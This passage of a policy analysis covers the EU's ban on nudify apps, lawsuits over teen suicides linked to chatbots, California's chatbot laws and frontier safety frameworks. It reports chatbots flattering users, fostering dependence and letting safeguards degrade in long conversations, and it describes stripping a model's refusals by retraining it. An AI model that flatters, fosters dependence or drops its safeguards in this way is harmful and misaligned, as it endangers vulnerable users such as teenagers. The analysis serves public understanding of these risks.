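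Lino is an open-weight image model. Its developer removed sexual material from the training data and trained the model to refuse requests for nudes. A stranger then retrains it on pornography and offers the result online as a tool for making fake nudes. Köver interprets the new rules as treating the altered model as a new product, for which the person who altered it is liable. That is probably right if the stranger runs a business, but the regulation has no explicit provision to that effect. The interpretation is based on the Act's general definition of a provider and on the wording about significant technical modification, which limits what the original developer is responsible for.

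Those words are very open to interpretation. Retraining a model on new pictures is probably significant, while deleting a filter supplied as a separate file probably isn't. An easy alteration that thousands of people have already made is harder to classify. The Act's market rules also apply only to commercial activity, so they may not cover a hobbyist who gives the altered model away. An EU criminal-law reform would cover AI systems adapted to produce CSAM, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), but lawmakers have not yet formally adopted it.

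Lino's original developer could also argue that publishing bare weights does not put an AI system on the market. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The preamble suggests otherwise, since it mentions open-source releases as one way of distributing a system. Under the preamble, the developer is expected to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable for that kind of release. In practice this may mean improving the next version, because nobody can recall the copies already released.

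### Enforcement and fines

The law is clearest about Reveal, whose owner may be anonymous and abroad. Regulators will therefore find it easy to show that the worst products are illegal, but hard to reach the people who run them. The law is least clear about Easel, whose developer has an office and a legal department.

National authorities enforce most of the ban. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work, according to a press report that Köver cites. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok on X falls into both categories.

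The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system, and appoint independent auditors, and it must publish its decisions. These powers go well beyond what Thorn could do with the companies that signed its commitments, or what METR can do without Anthropic's consent. But for a system inside a very large platform, the preamble makes the platform's own risk reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) the "first point of entry". Vergnolle found no mention of Grok as a risk in X's reports, so an investigator who relied on them would have missed it, though the AI Office is free to look further.

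The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000. This lower limit protects small nudify businesses from ruin as well as honest small developers. An order to leave the EU market may threaten such a business more, if authorities can enforce it.

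The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but fines are hard to collect from anonymous companies overseas. The Commission has started with the companies that lead users to the apps. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day of the ban. It used the DSA because the new ban covers those who provide or use an AI system, not the app stores that list it. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

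### Objections to the ban

Companies have good reason to complain that the standard is vague, since they risk a fine of up to 7% of turnover over words such as "reasonable" and "adequate". When the new ban took effect, the European Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out. Even final guidelines may not settle much, since the Commission describes the earlier ones as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

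A cautious developer may respond to the uncertainty by blocking more harmless requests, as happened when OpenAI added an extra layer of refusals. The regulation partly addresses this by exempting consensual medical images, clothing try-on tools that expose no intimate parts, and edits that make a picture no more explicit. If the law had instead required a particular filter, providers could have installed it and done nothing more, even after users had learned to defeat it. Final guidelines with worked examples and failure rates would reduce the uncertainty without prescribing a technique.

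AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated systems, warned during the negotiations against making open-weight developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver's summary, it feared that this would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The final text partly meets this objection, because developers do not have to prevent misuse that requires significant technical modification. Small companies may still find it expensive to keep up if OpenAI and Google set the state of the art. The preamble's test is whether safeguards are reasonable "for the specific AI system", and it does not mention the provider's budget.

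Critics like Vergnolle, who would rather see Europe enforce the rules it already has, are harder to answer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement of Article 5 as "highly fragmented and decentralized", and a new ban does not give regulators more staff. Still, better enforcement of the DSA would not have reached the small nudify apps.

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. However, only eight members, all women, had manipulated pictures online at the time, and some of the other results were leftover search entries for pages that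 may never have held a picture.

Shultz and colleagues found that 22 members were the subject of "gateway" sites, which link to a nudify app from a page about a particular person. These sites make no pictures themselves, so the ban does not obviously apply to them. The researchers want the EU to cover gateway sites and to place duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. They argue that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites, which would explain why rules for large platforms have not stopped it. This will also make the new ban difficult to enforce, and it is too early to tell whether the ban reduces the number of victims.

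### The duties that the Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus regulation that created this ban also delayed a much larger set of safety duties. The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets essential services, to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts or toys. It also softened the duty to train staff in using AI. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, described this as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

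Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once the standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, although those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to.

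The transition rules also weaken the incentive to improve a product. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company can therefore benefit from launching early and then avoiding significant design changes.

The deepfake ban began to apply less than five months after it was signed, partly because it did not depend on technical standards. Lawmakers instead left the details to providers, regulators and courts, which is also why companies find the ban vague.

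Providers of generative AI must also mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. This duty took full effect on the same day, 2 December, which was the deadline for providers already on the market before August. The companies that signed Thorn's commitments had promised only to consider watermarks, but in the EU they now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if they leave their output unmarked.

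## Chatbots, teenagers and California's two laws

While sexual deepfakes usually harm someone other than the person using the tool, chatbots often put their own users at risk. The danger can build over months of conversation in which no single message looks alarming. Since 2024, bereaved parents have asked American courts to treat chatbots as badly designed products. California has passed two laws on chatbots. The second, signed in September 2026, requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot.

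### Design choices that can endanger a young user

Chatbots tend to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and people often prefer answers that flatter them or share their view. Sycophancy does little harm when someone wants praise for a poem. But a 15-year-old who is convinced that his friends despise him needs someone to question that belief, and a sycophantic chatbot may help him find evidence for it instead.

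Memory can strengthen a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. A chatbot that recalls earlier conversations is a better tutor, because it can return to the equations a pupil got wrong last week. But it can also bring up a private fear from last month, which can make it seem like a friend who knows the user better than his family does. Romantic role-play strengthens the attachment further. An adult who flirts with an invented character probably knows it isn't real, but a 14-year-old with no experience of relationships may find it harder to stay emotionally detached.

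Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of gloomy messages can outweigh what it learned in safety training. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges, as quoted in Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025). In the company's example, a chatbot correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but gives an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. People in distress may well have the longest conversations, so the safeguards can fail the users who most need them.

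Memory, warmth and role-play have harmless uses, and many adults want them. The design problem is mostly deciding which features to switch off, for which users, and how to identify those users. A company can't adjust the features for children if it doesn't know which users are children, and asking for a date of birth works only if the child is honest.

### The Setzer case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February at 14. Garcia alleged that the product was designed mainly for sexual role-play but presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Her lawyers also said that Character.AI had few or no ways to protect him or alert an adult.

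Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This early ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

The case ended without an answer to that question. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. Google was involved because both founders had worked there before starting Character.AI and later returned (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties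 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A settlement spares a family a trial, but other companies learn little from it about which design would have been acceptable.

### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their argument in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* is largely about design. They allege that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to foster dependence, giving it a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a strong tendency to agree with users and a habit of prolonging conversations.

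The Raines also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed it to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day that January to more than 300 by April.

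The Raines conclude that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. The first change can be read more charitably, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed teenager with nobody to talk to. Telling the model to stay in the conversation is defensible if it reliably steers the user towards help. But OpenAI later admitted that the model could become less reliable in long conversations, which this instruction encouraged. The rise in Adam's use is weaker evidence, because he may have turned to ChatGPT more often as his condition got worse.

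OpenAI replied in court that November. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told PC Gamer that the response was "disturbing", in part because OpenAI had argued that Adam broke its terms of use.

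The figures from the two sides don't contradict each other. Ars Technica reported that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Some of those mentions may be the referrals that OpenAI counts in its defence. A chatbot can also recommend a hotline a hundred times and still do harm between those referrals. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how the referrals fitted into the rest of the conversation. The terms-of-use argument is a poor defence of the design, whatever a court makes of it. Some suicidal teenagers will predictably use a chatbot this popular, and forbidding them to talk about suicide does not protect them.

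By the start of December 2026, no court had decided who was right. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), on handling the ChatGPT suits together, lists Raine among the cases. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, the families in San Francisco did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

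One of the newer cases shows how hard such harm can be to detect. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for words about self-harm would not flag either word.

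### The states' lawsuits and Meta's leaked rules

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Florida had already done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, including to parents, and cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out who was a child. These cases are at an early stage, and the main charge has the same limitation as Virginia's case against xAI, because it depends on what the company told the public.

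In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic" or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those examples erroneous and said it had removed them. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* credits this report and Adam Raine's death with drawing public attention to California's first chatbot bill.

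The leak is unusually good evidence about design because it revealed written instructions that treated the behaviour as acceptable. Most chatbot failures leave room for doubt about whether the company intended them. No court has ruled on those instructions. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, which Bernard and Hendrix say may have encouraged the suits against OpenAI, was about teenagers and social media.

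### What the companies introduced, and when

The companies have since added a good deal of protection for minors. Most of the dates below come from their own announcements.

| Date | Company | Step | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Google | Opened Bard, later renamed Gemini, to teenagers with extra content limits | None of the events described above |
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis messages, content limits for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | Sewell Setzer's death; Garcia sued the same week |
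| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for under-18s | Garcia's suit |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Activity reports for parents | Garcia's suit |
| August 2025 | Meta | Training to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters' report, about two weeks earlier |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, including alerts about acute distress | The Raines' suit, a month earlier |
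| November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Several suits; California's first law, signed in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | The Raines' suit; California's first law, in force that month |
| January 2026 | Meta | Pause in teenagers' access to AI characters | Reuters' report; California's first law |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Better recognition of risk that builds up over time | OpenAI's admission about long conversations, nine months earlier |

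Anthropic instead requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. This keeps out teenagers who are honest about their age, but the company still has to find those who lie.

Apart from Google's content limits, every step in the table followed a death, a lawsuit or a damaging report. This order does not prove that the pressure caused the changes, since age estimation takes time to build and OpenAI may have started before the Raines sued. But Meta's decision to retrain its chatbots two weeks after the leak was probably a response to it. Almost none of these steps was legally required at the time. Lawsuits and journalism therefore worked to some extent, as opponents of new regulation could argue, but only after children had died or Reuters had obtained a confidential document.

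Some safeguards also depend heavily on families. OpenAI's parental controls apply only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and a teenager in serious trouble at home may have no parent who would think to do this. OpenAI's age estimation doesn't rely on parents, because it uses signals such as the age of the account and the hours when someone is active, but it will misjudge some people. An adult mistaken for a child can get the full version back by proving their age, for instance with a selfie, but has to give up more personal data to correct the company's mistake.

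The May 2026 update comes closest to addressing the fault that OpenAI had admitted. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice subtle or gradually changing signs of risk. This is the right problem to work on, but OpenAI's description of a fix is not evidence that fewer teenagers come to harm.

### Tests that compared several chatbots

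McBain and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinical experts rated how much risk a direct answer to each would carry. The researchers then put every question to each chatbot 100 times, collecting 9,000 answers.

None of the three chatbots directly answered the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. For questions between these extremes, none of the chatbots distinguished well between levels of risk. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini also avoided directly answering harmless questions that a worried friend or a student might ask, such as requests for statistics, so a lower rate of direct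 answers is not necessarily better.

This careful test covered only single questions, so it did not show how a chatbot treats a teenager or what happens after several hundred messages. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection of children online, came closer to testing both in November 2025, with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab. Testers posed as teenagers with mental health problems and talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots usually responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide, but in longer, more realistic conversations they missed warning signs and got distracted. The testers judged all four unsafe for mental health support.

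The second test depends more on the testers' judgement, and Common Sense Media has an interest in the result because it lobbies for laws in this area. But its finding about long conversations matches what OpenAI admitted against its own interest. Both tests predate the May 2026 update and the current models, so they are a poor guide to which chatbot is safest today. They are more useful for showing how to test, since a company that tests only single questions is likely to miss the most important failure, which appears in long conversations.

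### SB 243, the first law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Along with a New York law, it was one of the first laws on companion chatbots, and it was the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California law defines a companion chatbot roughly as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This could include a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT as well as an app that offers invented characters.

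The law requires the "operator", meaning whoever offers the chatbot to users in California, to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The usual term for an operator in this field is "deployer", although OpenAI, Google and Meta are both developers and deployers. According to a summary by EPIC, an American privacy group, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

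These extra duties are weak because an operator that never learns a user's age doesn't owe them. Three hours is also a long time for a 13-year-old to talk to a chatbot before anyone suggests stopping. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, as saying that industry pressure had left the law "basically a Nothing Burger". That is too harsh, since the suicide protocol protects users of every age and the right to sue gives the law some force. But the law doesn't require anyone to test a chatbot before release.

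Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. In his veto message, reproduced by the California Legislature, he agreed that the harms were "abhorrent" but said he did not want to "effectively ban" the technology for young people. He promised to work on a new bill the next year.

### Adam's Law

That bill became SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 in the final vote, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is far more specific than SB 243, and most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

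It contains no general duty of care. Successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026) show that an earlier version would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to a minor. Lawmakers removed that duty before the final vote, along with an explicit mention of punitive damages and a plan for the attorney general to publish yearly reports on the audits. Without the general duty, companies know more clearly what they must do, but families will find it harder to use the law against a harmful design that it does not list.

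An operator can either determine its users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. If it determines ages, it relies first on an age signal that another California law requires phone operating systems and app stores to supply. The second option removes the advantage that SB 243 gave to companies that did not know their users' ages.

Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children from the chatbot's design, configuration and operation. The assessment covers foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has found.

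Several of the protections for every child deal directly with the design choices at issue in the Setzer and Raine cases. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, notifications are off, and the chatbot does not remember younger teenagers' past conversations. Operators can turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening other safeguards. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively, claiming to be conscious, discouraging them from confiding in an adult, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

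If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It does not have to notify a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm.

An outside auditor must check the operator's compliance by 1 January 2029, or before the operator releases its first chatbot to the public if that is later, and then every two years. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on registering AI auditors. The second version should apply because, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state enacted AB 1405 on 9 September. The operator sends a summary of the audit to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential,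 so parents will see only the short summary that the operator writes.

Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audit until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups a large expense, but it may also cover Character.AI, a far smaller company than OpenAI, Google or Meta, even though its product led to the first of these lawsuits. Revenue is a poor measure of the risk to teenagers because a small company can have many teenage users.

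**Enforcement.** Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages, but only for violations of the protections for children just described. Only a public prosecutor can act if an operator skips the risk assessment or the audit, the steps closest to safety by design.

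The transition also seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors. That deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 with most other new California laws. The replacement duties start six months later. Operators must keep the suicide protocol throughout, but between January and July neither law appears to require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit content.

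### One product change under the new law

Wren is a hypothetical homework chatbot with 40,000 teenage users in California. In September 2027 its owner wants to add a memory so that Wren can greet pupils by nickname and ask how last week's exam went. Wren will also send "I've missed you" to anyone who has been away for two days.

Wren might not have counted as a companion chatbot when it was only a homework tool, but it probably does now that it keeps up something like a friendship. The change also materially alters what Wren does, which makes it a substantial modification that the owner has to assess before release. The testers hold 300-message conversations from accounts registered to 14-year-olds and find that the new version returns to a user's unhappiness more often than the old one, even when the user has moved on to chemistry.

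The law does not forbid the release at this point, but the owner has to reduce the risk by reasonable means. The owner chooses to stop Wren from storing anything about self-harm, eating or family conflict. If the testers had asked only single questions, they would not have found the problem. The law requires an explanation if a company relies solely on public benchmarks, but it doesn't set a minimum length for test conversations.

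The owner then has to set the defaults. Memory is off for users under 16 until a parent turns it on, and users aged 16 and 17 can have it from the start if the controls work. Notifications are off for all users under 18. Even if a parent allows them, a message saying "I've missed you" is a bad idea, because operators must try to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. The owner changes the message to a reminder about homework.

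Wren earns $20 million a year, so it needs no audit before 2032. Once a company above the $500 million threshold has had its first audit, it would need another before releasing any substantial change that its own risk assessment links to greater danger for children. This gives the company a reason to find no increase in risk. The auditor may notice later, but by then the change could have been in use for up to two years.

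Suppose a fault leaves memory switched on for 3,000 users aged 14 for a month. If a court finds one negligent violation affecting all of them, the penalty could reach $5,000 per child, or $15 million in total, which is three-quarters of Wren's yearly revenue. The court could also set a much lower figure. A parent could also sue, but would have to show that the fault caused actual harm and, for emotional harm, serious distress.

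### Objections to Adam's Law

Age checks reduce privacy, and much of that loss falls on adults. A person who talks to a chatbot about an illness or a divorce has good reason not to want an identity document linked to the conversation. California's approach favours privacy over reliable ages, because the phone's signal gives only an age bracket, based on the age entered when someone sets up the device. A child can easily get around this, for instance by using a parent's old phone. An operator could avoid age checks by treating everyone as a child, but few companies will want to limit adults to two hours a day.

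Newsom's worry about lost access applies to his own law too. Some teenagers talk to a chatbot because they have nobody else, or because the adults around them are the problem. The law allows chatbots to give age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, which partly addresses this worry. But a cautious company may train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a child sounds sad, and a one-hour limit can cut off a conversation at a bad moment.

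A company can also avoid most of the duties by excluding children altogether. It then only has to follow the rules on age and publish a description of how it does this. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors before the law existed, and others may decide that teenagers aren't worth the expense. The result could be close to the ban that Newsom vetoed, and some teenagers might pretend to be adults and get a version without the protections. Supporters can answer that losing a companion chatbot may do a child no harm, especially given how the four chatbots performed in Common Sense Media's test. Neither side has good evidence on how many teenagers these products help and how many they hurt, which is a reason to measure the effects after July 2027.

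Business groups objected mainly to the burden. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version overly prescriptive, TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network thought it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The final law deletes the overlapping duties and delays audits for smaller companies, but it remains prescriptive. It sets one-hour and two-hour limits for which the text cites no supporting research, although fixed limits are easy for parents to check. Advocates for young people were divided. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bill in April, as the California Senate recorded, while the youth group Encode supported it.

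Companies also face different rules in different states, and nine state courts may now reach different conclusions about the same OpenAI product. Much of this variation is expensive, but a company can usually comply by following the strictest rule everywhere. SB 1119 reduces duplication by accepting a risk assessment or audit done for another law if its scope is similar. State rules would conflict if, for example, one state required a company to notify parents in a situation where another forbade it. A single federal law could prevent that, but if it overrode state law with weaker rules, children in California would lose protections they had just gained. The EU may add its own rules with the proposed KIDS Act, so even a uniform American rule would not give a global company one standard to design for.

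## Frontier safety frameworks and the laws built on them

While Adam's Law covers chatbots that children use, other laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These laws aim to prevent disasters such as biological attacks or people losing control of AI systems. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels built them around the safety framework, a document that AI companies had devised for themselves. The four developers with the best grades for their frameworks have all since loosened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. It therefore matters whether the laws require companies to meet a level of safety or only to publish their current promises.

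### How a framework works

A framework consists mainly of promises in the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". The developer names a capability that could cause a disaster, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold, the level at which that capability calls for more protection. It tests new models against the threshold and commits to safeguards that depend on the result, such as stricter filters or tighter security around the model's weights. The developer also specifies who decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

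OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the company score each model without safeguards and again with them. The first score determined how closely OpenAI guarded the model, and the second determined whether the company could release it.

Tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that fails an easy biology exam is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but passing does not show that a model could. Anthropic (2026) described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025 despite the uncertainty.

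### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic is concerned that such a system could speed up AI development so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which it defines as a doubling of the rate.

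Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, which is a bigger change than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit. Effective scale then grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow by 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on things like the supply of chips.

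The pace must also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Suppose chips run short, so that overall progress stays at 9 times a year even though AI tools make Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Under the July revision, the threshold has not been crossed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend gives little sign of runaway progress. But the same model could cross the threshold in a year when chips were plentiful, so the test depends on conditions across the industry as well as on the model. It may also be hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed, since METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace had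 a wide range, although METR was measuring something slightly different.

If a model does cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and red-teaming that finds more faults than its public reward scheme does. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer's controls should also stop its chief executive from getting around the rules. Anthropic does not promise to meet this higher standard on its own.

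The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. An outside review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and its public report leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. METR's work at Anthropic goes beyond this minimum, but the policy does not require Anthropic to continue it.

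### The Seoul commitments and their results

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise did not depend on what other companies did.

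The commitments probably helped to spread frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, but Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published their first ones around the Paris deadline, and xAI published a draft. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed the commitments in Seoul, but they faced no consequences for failing to publish a framework beyond some bad grades.

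Anthropic's framework received the Institute's highest grade, a B-. xAI's received a D, just above the D- given to Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which had not published frameworks. The reviewers said xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also wanted more numerical thresholds and more independent audits.

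The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul promises, has also graded developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites the group's grades of B- for Anthropic and C or worse for the other leading developers. The two gradings agree closely at the top, though both come from groups that want stricter rules.

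### How four companies loosened their promises to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of protections against theft. In the worst case it would withdraw a model from use or delete the weights, although it thought this would rarely be necessary.

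Version 2.2 also had an exception, in footnote 17. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Readers who took the policy as an unconditional promise had missed this footnote, though Anthropic had put the promise itself in the main text.

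The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy made the exception the general rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, and the promise lasts only while it believes the lead is significant. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic has to catch up with them.

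These promises don't cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

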